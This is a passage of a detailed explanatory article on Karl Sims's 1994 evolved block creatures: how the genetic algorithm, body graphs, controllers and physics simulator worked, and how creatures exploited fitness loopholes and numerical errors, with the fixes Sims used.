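# Karl Sims's 1994 evolved block creatures and the loopholes they exploited

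## What Sims built in 1994 and how the creatures evolved

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* is a simulated evolution project that Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher and artist, published in 1994 while working at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. His program generated creatures out of rectangular blocks, put each one into a simulated physical world, measured how well it swam, walked or jumped, and bred the next generation from the best performers. The bodies and the controllers that moved them both evolved this way, and Sims designed neither himself. Within 100 generations, the program had produced paddlers, water snakes, inchworms and hoppers that moved much like animals.

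Some creatures scored well in ways Sims had not intended. Tall ones toppled over, and the program counted the speed of the fall. Some swimmers drew energy from numerical errors in the simulator, and some jumpers shot into the air because of a fault in the collision code. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) rank Sims's creatures among the most iconic products of digital evolution, the study of evolutionary processes that run inside computers. They describe the failures as well as the successes. Toppling could beat walking because of what the program was free to change and what it measured.

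### Sims and the Connection Machine

Sims took his first degree, in life sciences, at MIT in 1984 and a master's degree in computer graphics at the MIT Media Lab in 1987. The MacArthur Foundation's *Karl Sims* (1998), a short biography from the year he received a MacArthur fellowship, dates his two periods at Thinking Machines to 1984–87 and 1990–96. A biology graduate was an unusual hire for a computer company, but Sims says in Le Random's interview *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology* (2025) that he had also taken classes in computer graphics, and that his roommate Brewster Kahle, who later founded the Internet Archive, introduced him to the people there.

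His official title was artist in residence. He said in MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Karl Sims Podcast* that his job was to test new software and to make animations that showed off what the company's computer could do. He had already made two animated films with particle effects and simulated growth, and in 1991 he had published a method for evolving pictures, in which a person picks the parents of the next batch from a screen of images. For the block creatures, the program picked the parents using a computed score instead.

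The company's computer, the Connection Machine, split a job among many processors that worked at the same time. Sims calls it a "refrigerator-sized GPU", after the graphics chips that now do the same kind of work. He used the CM-5 model for the creatures. *The Network Architecture of the Connection Machine CM-5* (Leiserson, Abuhamdeh and colleagues, 1992) describes a machine with 32 to 16,384 processing nodes, each with a 32-megahertz processor and 32 megabytes of memory. Sims quotes his run times for 32 processors, the bottom of that range. Simulated evolution suits such a machine because each creature's swimming test is independent of the others, so dozens can run at once.

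Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in August 1994, a month after Sims's first paper on the creatures came out. Online copies of the paper now have the note "No longer there" under the company's name.

### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm searches for solutions to a task by imitating breeding. The programmer supplies a code that can describe many possible solutions, a way to score them, and a procedure for copying the descriptions with random changes. Each coded description is a genotype. The phenotype is what the program builds from the genotype and tests, which in Sims's case was a body with its controller. The program computes a number called the fitness measure from the phenotype's behaviour, and this number determines which genotypes survive and how many offspring each one has.

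An invented case, much simpler than Sims's, illustrates the method. A genotype is two numbers, the length of a paddle and its strokes per second. The program makes ten such pairs at random, builds ten paddlers and measures how far each travels in ten seconds. It discards the eight that travelled least, copies the other two four times each, and changes the numbers in the copies slightly at random. Most changes make a paddler slower, and the program discards those copies after the next test, but a few make it faster. After many rounds the paddlers are fast, although the program was never given any rules about how to paddle well.

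Lehman and colleagues compare this procedure to a horse breeder mating the fastest horses. But a breeder watches the horses run and would notice one that covered the course in some unwanted way, whereas the program selects creatures only by their fitness score. The fitness measure therefore has to capture everything the experimenter wants, because the algorithm favors creatures that score higher even when they do so in ways the experimenter didn't want.

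Hugo de Garis, Ngo and Marks, and van de Panne and Fiume had already used optimisation to generate controllers that made two-dimensional stick figures move. The researchers designed the figures, and the computer searched only for a way to drive them. Sims let the program change the body as well, in three dimensions. This freedom matters for the exploits because it allowed a body to evolve into a tower that moved by falling over, which a stick figure with fixed legs could not do.

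### From graph to body

In Sims's system, a creature's genotype is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way connections. Each node describes a rigid block, and each connection describes how to attach one block to another. To grow a creature, the program starts at a root node, makes its block, and follows the connections outwards, making another block each time it reaches a node. The blocks form a hierarchy in which every block except the root is attached to one parent.

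A node holds the dimensions of its block and the type of joint that links the block to its parent. Sims allowed seven types, including a rigid joint, which doesn't move, a revolute joint, which turns about one axis like a door hinge, and a spherical joint, which moves like a shoulder. The node also sets limits on the joint's movement, and spring forces push the joint back when it passes them. A connection records where the child block attaches to the surface of its parent, the child block's orientation and scale, and whether it is a mirror image. Sims stored these values separately so that a mutation could change one without changing the others.

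A connection may lead from a node back to itself or around a loop of several nodes. Such a cycle would add blocks forever, so each node has a recursive limit, which sets how many blocks it can produce in a cycle. For example, a single node that connects to itself with a limit of five grows into a chain of five blocks. If the connection also has a scale of 0.8, each block is four-fifths the size of the one before, so the chain tapers like a tail. A connection can also be flagged to apply only when the recursion ends, which puts a hand or a tail tip at the end of a chain instead of on every block.

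A creature grows duplicate limbs when several connections run from one node to the same child. A body node with two connections to a single leg node, one of them reflected, produces a left leg and a right leg from one description. A mutation that lengthens the leg node then lengthens both legs, so the creature stays symmetrical. Random changes to a body would otherwise tend to leave it lopsided. Because nodes are reused, changing one number can also change the creature's whole shape. In the five-block chain above, doubling the length of one node doubles the length of all five blocks.

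In his hand-made examples of the scheme, Sims labels the nodes "body", "leg segment" and "head" for the reader's benefit. The program has no category of leg or head, and a block is a leg only in the sense that it ends up pushing against the ground.

### Sensors, neurons and effectors

Each creature has a controller, which Sims calls its brain. Numbers enter the controller at sensors, pass through neurons, and leave at effectors, the simulated muscles. These signals vary continuously and can be positive or negative, so a single effector can both push and pull. Real muscles can only pull, so they work in opposed pairs. Sims accepted the loss of realism because the program then didn't have to evolve these pairs.

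The creatures have three kinds of sensor. Joint-angle sensors measure how far each joint has turned. Contact sensors, one for each face of each block, give 1.0 when something touches the face and −1.0 when nothing does. They don't distinguish between the ground and another part of the same creature. Photosensors give the direction of a light source relative to the block, as three coordinates. Sims switched on contact sensors for tasks on land and photosensors for following a light.

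Each of Sims's neurons performs one of 23 functions, whereas the units in most artificial neural networks all add up their inputs and apply the same standard function to the total. Some of the 23 are arithmetic (sum, product, divide), some compare or choose (greater-than, min, max, if), and some are mathematical functions such as sine and logarithm. Others integrate, differentiate, smooth or remember values over time, or oscillate in a wave or a sawtooth. A neuron takes at most three inputs, from sensors, other neurons or constants, and multiplies each by a weight before applying its function. Sims remarks that the result resembles a dataflow program, a chain of small operations, more than a typical neural network. He expected the richer set of functions to make interesting behaviour more likely. The oscillators are especially useful for locomotion because they produce a rhythm even when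 their inputs never change, and applying that rhythm to a joint produces a crude stroke or step.

The creatures do not learn during their lives. Their weights change only by mutation between generations. Sims told Le Random that he "was using genetic algorithms to create neural nets", whereas people now use neural nets to create things.

An effector takes the value of one neuron or sensor, multiplies it by a weight, and applies the result as a force or torque at one degree of freedom of a joint. Sims capped each effector's maximum strength in proportion to the largest cross-section of the two blocks the joint connects. Cross-section grows with the square of a creature's size and mass with the cube, so a creature twice as large in every direction has effectors four times as strong but weighs eight times as much, which makes it half as strong for its weight. The strength of real animals scales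 the same way. The cap stops the program from making a creature faster simply by enlarging it.

One genotype encodes both the body and its controller. Each node of the body graph contains a smaller graph of sensors, neurons and effectors, and the program copies this circuit whenever it makes a block from that node. A creature whose six legs come from one leg node therefore has six similar circuits, each using the sensor readings from its own leg. Neurons can also take signals from the parent block or from child blocks, so neighbouring parts can coordinate. Another group of neurons, which belongs to no block, is copied only once per creature and can serve as a central clock.

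Sims's paper for SIGGRAPH, the leading computer graphics conference, describes an evolved swimmer with four flippers. Its genotype specifies eight neurons, two joint-angle sensors and two effectors, while the controller grown from it has seventeen neurons, eight sensors and eight effectors. A greater-than neuron and a sum neuron each appear four times, matching the four flippers. A wave oscillator, a memory neuron and an absolute-value neuron each appear twice. A sawtooth oscillator, another wave oscillator and an interpolating neuron each appear once, as expected for the central group. The signals reaching the effectors make the flippers paddle in a cycle, which moves the creature forward.

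It is unclear exactly how the seventeen neurons produce the stroke. Sims observes that such a controller is hard to analyse and that some of its components may do nothing. He counted this as a benefit of the method, since the experimenter can get a working controller without understanding it. But it also means that the experimenter learns how a creature earns its score mainly by watching it move.

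### The simulated world

Brain, body and world form a closed loop in which the effectors apply forces, the simulator computes how the blocks move, the sensors measure the result, and the neurons compute new values for the effectors. The neurons update twice per physics step, so a signal can pass through several of them without much delay.

The simulator has six parts, which Sims only summarises because physical simulation was not the subject of his papers. Roy Featherstone's method calculates the accelerations of the linked blocks. Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg numerical integration turns those accelerations into movement, using between one and five time steps for each thirtieth of a second. One routine detects collisions, another pushes colliding blocks apart with impulses or springs, and a friction model acts wherever surfaces touch. The last part, viscous drag, simulates water. For swimming, Sims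 turned gravity off and the drag on. For land, he did the reverse and added a flat ground.

### Selection, mutation and mating

An evolution begins with a population of random genotypes, typically 300. Sims used no hand-designed ancestors for the creatures he published, although in a few cases he started a second evolution from the products of an earlier one. Many random genotypes grow into unworkable bodies, so before the full fitness test the program assigns a fitness of zero to any creature that has too many blocks, or whose blocks still overlap after a short simulation has tried to push them apart. If too few of the initial population score above zero to fill the places for survivors, the program replaces the failures with new random genotypes.

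The program then tests each remaining creature for about ten seconds of simulated time and assigns it a fitness value. To save computation, it stops a test early if the creature is not moving or is doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous generation.

One fifth of the population, or 60 creatures, survives unchanged, and the survivors' offspring fill the 240 empty places. Each survivor has offspring in proportion to its fitness. The program chooses at random how to make each child. It copies a single parent with mutations 40% of the time, crosses two parents 30% of the time, and grafts one parent onto another 30% of the time.

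Mutation works through the genotype in a fixed order:

1. The program alters some of the values inside the nodes. Small adjustments are more likely than large ones, and their size is relative to the value itself, so a long block can change by a lot while a short one changes finely. A value can also flip its sign.
2. It adds a new random node to the graph.
3. It alters values in the connections, and sometimes redirects a connection to a different node.
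4. It adds and removes connections in the body graph. The neural graphs skip this step, since each neuron has a fixed number of inputs.
5. It deletes every node that nothing connects to, including the newcomer from step 2 if no connection has found it.

Sims mutated the body graph before the circuits inside it, because a change to the body can alter which neurons can connect to one another. He also scaled the mutation rates to the size of the graph, so that each genotype underwent at least one mutation on average. Otherwise, small graphs would often stay unchanged, and large ones would change so much that the children hardly resembled their parents.

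In crossover, the program lines up the nodes of two parents in two rows. It copies nodes from the first row, switches to the second at a random point, and may switch again. Each connection keeps pointing to the same relative position in the row, even if a different node is now there. In grafting, the program copies the first parent and redirects one of its connections to a random node in the second parent, so that this node and everything that grows from it become part of the child. A graft can put a flipper from one line of creatures onto the trunk of another. Children of two parents sometimes mutate as well, at a lower rate.

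On the CM-5, one processor kept the population and did the breeding while the others ran the tests. Some creatures took longer to simulate than others, depending on how complicated they were and how they tried to move, so Sims kept the processors busy by starting each new generation before the previous one's slowest tests had finished. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on 32 processors. That figure is plausible, because each test simulated ten seconds and Sims notes that most ran in nearly real time. With 300 creatures per generation, a run needed at most 30,000 tests, and 31 processors could give each test about 11 seconds in three hours.

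These settings let a successful design spread fast. The 60 survivors have four children each on average. If one creature acquires a trait that guarantees survival and always passes to its children, then with an average number of children it becomes five creatures after one generation, 25 after two and 125 after three, more than enough to fill all 60 places. Real inheritance is less faithful, but the highest scorers also have more than four children. Sims found that an interbreeding population often converged on a single type, while separate runs of the same task could produce quite different ones. He therefore ran many evolutions, each for 50 to 100 generations, and looked at the best creatures from each. An exploit spreads in the same way as a good swimming stroke, and a run in which the exploit appears first may never produce the stroke.

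### What evolved as intended

The swimming runs produced many simple creatures that paddled or wagged a tail. A few pulled themselves along with specialised sculling limbs. Some used a symmetrical pair of flippers, others used many similar ones, and several were long chains of blocks that wound through the water like snakes.

Sims used "walking" loosely to mean any movement over land. Many of the successful creatures were simple and shuffled or hobbled along fairly fast. Some moved like lizards on the corners of their blocks, while others wagged a limb in the air and rocked forward on the rest of the body. More complex creatures pushed or pulled themselves like inchworms, crawled on one or more legs, or bounded along by raising and lowering arm-like structures. Sims also took a water snake that had evolved to swim and evolved it further on land until it crawled.

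The jumping runs produced less variety, though some simple jumpers emerged. In a separate version of the system, pairs of creatures competed for control of a cube, and Sims saw blocking, shoving and grabbing.

To follow a light, a creature had to respond to something outside itself as well as move. Sims ran several trials for each creature with the light in a different place each time, and measured fitness as the average speed at which the creature moved towards it. Because of the averaging, a creature had to turn to score, however fast it swam. A creature that swims straight ahead at speed *v* and ignores the light approaches it at a speed of *v* cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between its path and the light. If the lights are placed, for example, ahead, to the left, behind and to the right (Sims's text does not specify his positions), the four trials give *v*, 0, −*v* and 0, and the average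 is zero.

Some creatures followed the light wherever it was. Others failed to turn towards it at certain angles, as one might expect when only a few directions are tested. In water, some evolved steering fins that responded to the photosensors, and others steered by changing the angle of their beating paddles. Sims could lead a reliable follower along any path by moving the light, and could make it flee the light by reversing the sign of its photosensor signals. Neither his 1994 papers nor Lehman and colleagues report an exploit for this task.

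Sims expected users to give up control over details in exchange for complexity that would be hard to design by hand, while keeping some influence through their choice of fitness measure. If users disliked the results, he suggested that they pick the appealing winners from several evolutions and start new evolutions from those. This lets a person guide the process at intervals without having to watch 30,000 tests.

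### Where the exploits are on record

An exploit is a behaviour that scores well in a way the experimenter did not intend. Some exploits use a loophole in the measure. A creature that topples over, for example, can earn a high score for speed without walking, even though it obeys the simulated physics and its speed is measured correctly. Other exploits depend on an error in the simulated physics that gives a creature energy or momentum it could not have in reality. Experimenters can close a loophole by changing the test, but they have to fix a physics error in the simulator's code.

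The earliest written evidence of the exploits is in two papers Sims published in 1994. *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, from the July SIGGRAPH proceedings, covers swimming, walking, jumping and following. *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, from the Artificial Life IV proceedings, covers the contest for the cube. Both papers describe a method and its results, and mention the exploits only in passing. In each, Sims mentions falling over to explain why he lets a creature settle into a stable low position before its test begins. He also warns in both that evolving creatures will inevitably find any bug that leaks energy, even round-off errors, and adds that this is an amusing but perhaps impractical way to debug a simulator. He does not say which bugs his own creatures had found.

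*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) presents a video of just over four minutes that shows the intended behaviours, and points to a second, "Virtual Creature Bloopers", with outtakes of unexpected methods of cheating. The same page mentions a 1994 episode of the American television series *Scientific American Frontiers* in which the presenter, Alan Alda, discusses the project and some additional footage appears. Film is good evidence that a behaviour occurred but weaker evidence of its cause, because a creature that shoots across the screen looks much the same whichever line of code is at fault.

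In *The Power of Simulation*, Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who wrote about watching the video, reports that some creatures moved by hitting themselves with paddle-like limbs because of a bug in how the simulation conserved momentum. To support this, she quotes Sims's general warning about energy leaks, which doesn't mention paddles. She doesn't say where she got the detail, which may have come from footage or conversation.

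*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Grabowski and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account. It appeared as a preprint in 2018, 24 years after Sims's papers, and in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Lehman and colleagues had asked researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for first-hand stories of results that surprised them. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, and Sims is listed on both versions. His creatures appear under two of the collection's four headings. The toppling walkers are under "misspecified fitness functions", which corresponds to loopholes in the measure, and the energy-gaining swimmers and jumpers are under "unintended debugging", which corresponds to faults in the simulator.

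The collection is meant to preserve anecdotes that researchers had until then passed on by word of mouth, and its editors describe it as fact-checked. Its accounts of Sims's cases are authoritative because they come from Sims, who ran the experiments, but they rest at least in part on his memory of work from the early 1990s. They are also brief, with a few sentences on each exploit and no measurements or code.

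The 1994 papers describe the simulator after its repairs. The SIGGRAPH paper presents an accurate integration method that adjusts its own time step. Only the 2018 collection reports that an earlier version used the simpler Euler method, and that twitching swimmers had exploited its errors. The 1994 papers also leave out the fault in the collision code and describe only the collision handling Sims ended up with. None of these accounts records how many of his runs ended in an exploit, or how many generations it took for one to appear.

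## Walking: creatures that grew tall and fell over

For walking, Sims switched gravity on and added flat ground with friction. He measured fitness as horizontal speed. In his first attempts, according to Lehman and colleagues, the score was a creature's average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, a measure that did not require legs, steps or staying upright.

Sims had hoped for limbs that pushed or bodies that moved like snakes, but the creatures became tall and rigid. They fell over, and the speed of the fall counted as speed of travel. Some somersaulted, which kept them moving forward for longer. Lehman and colleagues print frames of one such creature tumbling and link to a video. Film is better evidence of the cause here than it is for a fault in the collision code, because anyone can see the body tip over.

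### Why toppling pays

In Sims's first tests, each creature began in whatever posture its genotype described. A tall body therefore started its ten seconds with potential energy it had done no work to gain, and it only had to tip over to turn that energy into motion.

No account gives heights or speeds for the toppling creatures, so the numbers here are an illustration. A thin, uniform tower 10 metres tall, with friction holding its foot in place, has its centre of mass 5 metres up. When the tower falls flat, its centre of mass ends up 5 metres to one side of the foot. Over a ten-second test, that is an average horizontal speed of 0.5 metres per second, with no control. A tower twice as tall moves its centre of mass twice as far and scores twice as much.

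Taller towers take longer to fall, but most would still finish falling in time. The figures in the table are based on Earth's gravity and a starting lean of one degree.

| Height of tower | Sideways movement of centre of mass | Average speed over ten seconds | Time to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 3.1 s |
| 10 m | 5 m | 0.5 m/s | 4.3 s |
| 20 m | 10 m | 1.0 m/s | 6.1 s |
| 40 m | 20 m | 2.0 m/s | 8.6 s |

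Only above about 50 metres would such a tower still be falling when the test ended.

Sims capped effector strength, so a larger body handicaps a creature that moves by muscle, even though it helps one that grows tall and falls over.

Ignoring vertical speed meant that a creature dropping straight down scored nothing, but it gave little protection against toppling, since the thin tower's centre of mass moves sideways exactly as far as it drops. The somersaults also make sense on this model, because a plain tower has no forward speed left when it lands. Its centre of mass follows a quarter circle, moving mostly sideways at first and straight down at the end. A body that rolls over its leading end keeps moving, and every extra metre adds 0.1 metres per second to its average speed.

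### Why falling comes before walking

In a first generation of random genotypes, almost any body that starts off balance will fall, and taller bodies will tend to travel further when they do. They score even without a working controller. Mutations can then add a little to the score at a time by making the body taller, either by lengthening a block or by raising a recursive limit.

A random creature can travel only if an effector receives a changing signal, usually a rhythmic one, and the joint it drives moves the body against the ground. The push must also be stronger in one direction than in the other, or the creature slides back as far as it went forward.

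Falling also came first in *An Evolved Neural Controller for Bipedal Walking with Dynamic Balance* (2009), a study of a simulated two-legged robot in which the best early individual fell over almost immediately. The robot completed its walk only when the experimenters split the task into stages with their own fitness measures, beginning with a lean to the left that let it step with its right leg. Runs without the stages all got stuck in local optima, solutions that small changes make worse even though better ones exist elsewhere. Falling was only a failure in that study, but in Sims's system the body could change as well, so selection could improve a fall by making the body taller.

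Towers probably also survive mutation better than walkers do. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) cites Mertan and Cheney's (2025) argument that evolving brain and body together can undervalue offspring with newly mutated bodies, so that the search misses strong ones. This may be because the offspring inherit controllers suited to their parents' bodies. A walker with a longer leg may need different timing, a problem that taller towers avoid because falling requires no timing.

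*Genetic Robots* (2006), a programmer's account of a hobby project, describes the same failure in a two-dimensional world of masses and springs. The programmer rewarded robots for crossing a room and got a tall stick that fell over. Rewarding them instead for touching one wall and then the other produced a very wide body that collapsed and touched both. The programmer concluded that the real problem with such cheats is that more interesting machines start out slow and can hardly compete.

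Sims's selection would have had the same effect. Suppose a creature shuffles along at 0.1 metres per second, a promising start for a walker. If towers scoring 0.5 already fill all the places for survivors, the shuffler leaves no offspring. It might not even finish its test, because the program stopped poor performers early.

### Relaxation

Sims fixed this by changing the start of the test and keeping the same measure. According to his SIGGRAPH paper, the program first runs the simulation without friction or effector forces until the height of the creature's centre of mass reaches a stable minimum. Scoring begins after this relaxation step.

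With its effectors off, the creature can't brace its movable joints to hold itself up, and it can't push off before timing starts.

Turning friction off also removes the grip that holds up two loosely jointed legs leaning together like an open stepladder, so their feet slide apart and the body sinks. A frictionless floor can't push anything sideways either. When a tower falls, its centre of mass drops straight down as its foot slides out from under it, so the creature carries no sideways speed into the test. The height condition alone would not guarantee this, because a creature could roll along the ground with its centre of mass at a constant height.

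Waiting for a stable minimum gives each creature as long as it needs to settle. A fixed settling time would have to be long enough for the tallest body, which would waste computation on all the others. The minimum must be stable because a bouncing creature passes through low points before it comes to rest.

The 10-metre tower in the example would now be lying on the ground when scoring began, and would score zero unless it could move itself. A related result from later work on reset dependence is that the training protocol used to score bodies can change which bodies are best.

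The 1994 and 2018 accounts agree, but the later one is better evidence for what the creatures did, and the earlier one for how Sims stopped them. In 1994 Sims wrote only that "it can be necessary" to stop creatures from reaching high velocities "by simply falling over", which could be read as general advice about a precaution. Lehman and colleagues report that the falls happened when Sims first tried to evolve locomotion, and only they mention the tall, rigid bodies and the somersaults. They describe the repair as time set aside to relax the potential energy in a creature's initial stance, while Sims's fuller description also covers friction, effectors and the centre of mass.

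### What the repair leaves possible

Relaxation removes the energy a body can release by sinking on its own. But a body can be stable without being in its lowest position, like a domino standing on its end or a tower with a flat base.

Suppose the 10-metre tower is 1 metre wide and stands on its end. It would stay standing through relaxation, because its centre of mass has to rise about 2.5 centimetres to pass over the edge of the base before the tower can fall. When the tower falls, its centre of mass ends up 4.5 metres lower than it started. This releases about 180 times as much energy as the creature used to tip itself, and a small limb swinging near the top might be enough to start the fall.

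Neither Sims nor Lehman and colleagues report such towers after the repair, although rectangular blocks make flat bases easy to come by.

Relaxation rules out only the falls that would happen without any effort by the creature. A creature can still start flat, lift itself and then fall, but it has to supply the energy through its effectors, and the cap on their strength makes the lift harder for a large body. Doing this once still looks like a cheat, but a creature that does it repeatedly and moves forward each time has a gait. *Animated Artificial Life*, an account of how to simulate evolving creatures, borrows a description of human walking from the performance artist Laurie Anderson, in which a person continually almost falls and catches the fall with the next foot. On that description, a ban on falling would rule out walking too.

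Creatures competing for the cube could win by falling onto it. In his paper on that contest, Sims writes that relaxation discourages strategies that use only potential energy. It doesn't rule out falling entirely, since towers that tip themselves over and single falls are still possible.

*Genetic Robots* closed the loophole differently. It counted the whole distance for the first few generations, then gradually ignored more of the early movement, up to half of the distance travelled. Unstable machines spent the second half of the test flat on the ground, so their falls counted for less and less, and a walking machine finally evolved. Unlike relaxation, this method also works against towers that tip themselves over early, but a creature could still gain from delaying its fall until the scored part of the test. Sims similarly gave later velocities more weight when scoring swimming, but he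 doesn't mention doing so for land.

A third approach is to score stability directly. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) describes a four-legged robot whose tall, heavy legs made it prone to falling. The paper scores the distance walked, because scoring speed often leads to "quick sprint and fall" behaviour, and adds a stability term that favours steady gaits. Switching from speed to distance would not have helped Sims, because his test had a fixed length and a creature's average speed was its distance divided by ten. A stability term might have helped, but it would also have penalised creatures that moved by rocking or bounding, and Sims wanted to leave the style of movement open.

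### The gaits that evolved

Sims doesn't say which of his published walkers evolved with relaxation switched on, but most or all of them probably did, since he presents it as the way to prevent falling. The lizard-like and inchworm gaits suit a body that starts low and settled, because neither requires the body to rise far.

The hoppers, and the creatures that rocked forward by wagging a limb in the air, used rising and falling to move, but their own effectors supplied the energy. In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024) saw a technique similar to the wagging. Some of their simulated robots gained forward momentum by swinging limbs that never touched the ground.

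## Swimming: single pushes and energy from numerical error

Sims turned gravity off for swimmers, so a tall body had no stored energy to release by falling, and the swimming test needed no relaxation step. Swimmers could still have scored well by circling, or by pushing off once and gliding, so Sims wrote his fitness measure to discourage both. Other swimmers drew energy from errors in the simulator's arithmetic. The fitness measure could not stop them, so he had to change how the program computed motion.

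### The simulated water

The water in Sims's system is a rule for slowing blocks down. The program takes each exposed surface of a moving block, finds how fast the surface is moving at right angles to itself, and applies a force in the opposite direction:

*F* = −*k* *A* *v*ₙ

Here *A* is the area of the surface, *v*ₙ is the component of its velocity perpendicular to the surface, and *k* sets the viscosity of the water. A surface that slides in its own plane meets no drag.

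This is enough to make paddling work. A plate 1 metre long, half a metre wide and 10 centimetres thick has broad faces with ten times the area of its ends, so at the same speed it meets ten times as much drag moving flat side first as end first. A limb like this that moves backwards flat side first and returns end first gives the body a net push forwards. Long blocks also slide lengthwise more easily than sideways, so a chain of them can swim by winding from side to side, as the water snakes did.

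A creature can't swim just by moving a paddle faster in one direction than the other. If the paddle faces the same way on both strokes, the fast stroke meets more drag than the slow one but for a shorter time, and the two effects cancel exactly because the drag is proportional to speed. To swim, the creature has to turn or bend its surfaces between strokes.

The water never moves, so a flipper leaves no wake or eddies and cannot disturb the water around the next flipper. Sims called this a simple approximation, but good enough for swimming that looked realistic. The still water also means drag is the only outside force on a swimmer, so drag has to produce all of its forward motion.

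### Circling and gliding

Sims scored swimming by the speed of the creature's centre of mass. He used its maximum distance from the starting point, because distance along its path would have scored circling as highly as swimming straight. Circling is also easier to evolve, since a lopsided body turns as it pushes.

For example, a creature that swims at 1 metre per second around a circle with a radius of 1 metre covers 10 metres in a ten-second test, but never gets more than 2 metres from where it began. A creature that swims straight at 0.3 metres per second gets 3 metres away, so it scores higher under this rule. A gentle curve lowers the score only slightly. On a circle with a radius of 10 metres, the faster creature would still end up 9.6 metres from its start.

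A creature can glide after a single push, which an effector produces when a constant signal swings its joint to the limit and holds it there. Paddling needs a signal that keeps changing, so random controllers are more likely to produce a glider than a paddler.

The table compares two invented swimmers, a glider and a paddler. The glider reaches 2 metres per second with one stroke, then loses 63% of its speed every two seconds. The paddler swims at a steady 0.3 metres per second.

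| | Glider | Paddler |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the first five seconds | 3.7 m | 1.5 m |
| Distance in the last five seconds | 0.3 m | 1.5 m |
| Average speed | 0.40 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| Score if the last five seconds count triple | 4.6 | 6.0 |

The glider scores higher on average speed, so Sims gave more weight to velocities in the final phase of the test, which favours creatures that are still pushing at the end. He didn't publish the weights, so the tripling here is only an example. He also didn't explain how he combined this rule with the maximum distance.

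Extra weight on late velocity makes gliding less effective, but a fast enough glider can still win. In the example, a glider that started at 3 metres per second would score 6.9 and beat the paddler again. Large bodies also glide farther, because mass grows faster than surface area. A creature twice as large in every dimension glides twice as far from the same starting speed.

Sims describes both rules but doesn't say whether he had seen circlers or gliders before he added them. He may well have, because Taylor and Massey report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that single-push swimmers appeared in a 1999 rebuild of his system.

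### How the Euler method adds energy

The twitching swimmers exploited the Euler method, which the first version of Sims's simulator used to calculate movement.

A simulator cannot follow motion continuously. At a given moment it has the position and velocity of each block, and it can work out the acceleration from the forces. From these it has to compute the position and velocity a short time later. This interval is the time step, *h*. The Euler method assumes that nothing changes its rate during the step:

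- new position = old position + *h* × old velocity
- new velocity = old velocity + *h* × old acceleration

The method's answer is exact for a block drifting at constant speed, but it contains too much energy for a limb on a spring. If the limb is pulled to one side and starts with zero velocity, the method leaves it in the same place for the whole first step, with the spring still fully stretched. But the method also gives the limb the velocity that a full-strength pull produces. After one step, the spring holds as much energy as before, and the limb has energy of motion that nothing supplied.

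The size of the error is easy to derive. Let *x* be the limb's displacement, *v* its velocity, and *ω* its angular frequency, which is 2π times the number of swings per second. The spring gives it an acceleration of −*ω*²*x*, and its energy is proportional to *v*² + *ω*²*x*². One Euler step changes *x* to *x* + *hv* and *v* to *v* − *hω*²*x*. The new energy is then proportional to

(*v* − *hω*²*x*)² + *ω*²(*x* + *hv*)² = (1 + *ω*²*h*²)(*v*² + *ω*²*x*²)

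Expanding the squares cancels the two terms containing *xv*. Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (*ωh*)² wherever the limb is in its swing, so the error always adds energy.

With a time step of one thirtieth of a second, the gain depends on the frequency as follows:

| Swings per second | Energy gained per step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 110% |

At each step, a slow stroke gains about 1% in energy, while a rapid twitch more than doubles its energy. These figures illustrate the method and don't reconstruct Sims's simulator, because he never published the faulty equations or the step size they used. His later version typically took steps of at most one thirtieth of a second. The energy gain also depends on the exact form of the Euler method. A common variant updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position. With that variant,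 the energy in the same example would fluctuate but not keep growing.

At five swings per second, an undamped limb would multiply its energy more than four billion times in one second. Drag prevents this growth in slower movements. Let *c* be the drag on the limb per unit of speed and *m* its mass. At each step, the Euler method then removes a fraction *ch*/*m* of the limb's speed. If the limb swings freely enough to oscillate, its energy is multiplied on average by 1 − *ch*/*m* + (*ωh*)² per step. The half-hertz stroke dies away as it should if drag removes more than 1.1% of the limb's speed per step. This fits Lehman and colleagues' remark that the Euler method "worked well for typical motion" and that errors built up when creatures moved faster.

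### When drag pushes

The Euler method can also miscalculate drag. For a block slowed only by drag, each step multiplies the velocity by 1 − *ch*/*m*, which is nearly right when *ch*/*m* is small. If *ch*/*m* is above 1, the block reverses direction, which real drag could never cause, and if it is above 2, the block also speeds up.

Light parts with large surfaces have the highest values of *ch*/*m*. For a flat plate that moves face first, the drag and the mass both grow with the area of the face, so the ratio depends only on the plate's thickness. The next table, also an illustration, assumes a ratio of 0.3 for a plate 10 centimetres thick.

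| Thickness | *ch*/*m* | Velocity after one Euler step | Correct velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.3 | 0.70 of the original | 0.74 |
| 5 cm | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 2 cm | 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.22 |
| 1 cm | 3.0 | −2.00 | 0.05 |

The thinnest plate moves backwards at twice its original speed, then forwards at four times its original speed a step later. A few mutations to one of a block's dimensions could make the block this thin. Since drag is the only outside force on a swimmer, an error in calculating it can push the whole creature along.

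The 10-centimetre plate is thick enough to avoid this overshoot, but it can still gain energy by swinging quickly. On these figures, the spring error adds more energy than drag removes when the plate swings faster than about 2.6 times per second.

### Why the twitching parts were small

Lehman and colleagues write that the creatures twitched small body parts quickly, which gave them "free energy" and propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. They don't explain why the parts were small, but Sims's rules for effectors may explain it.

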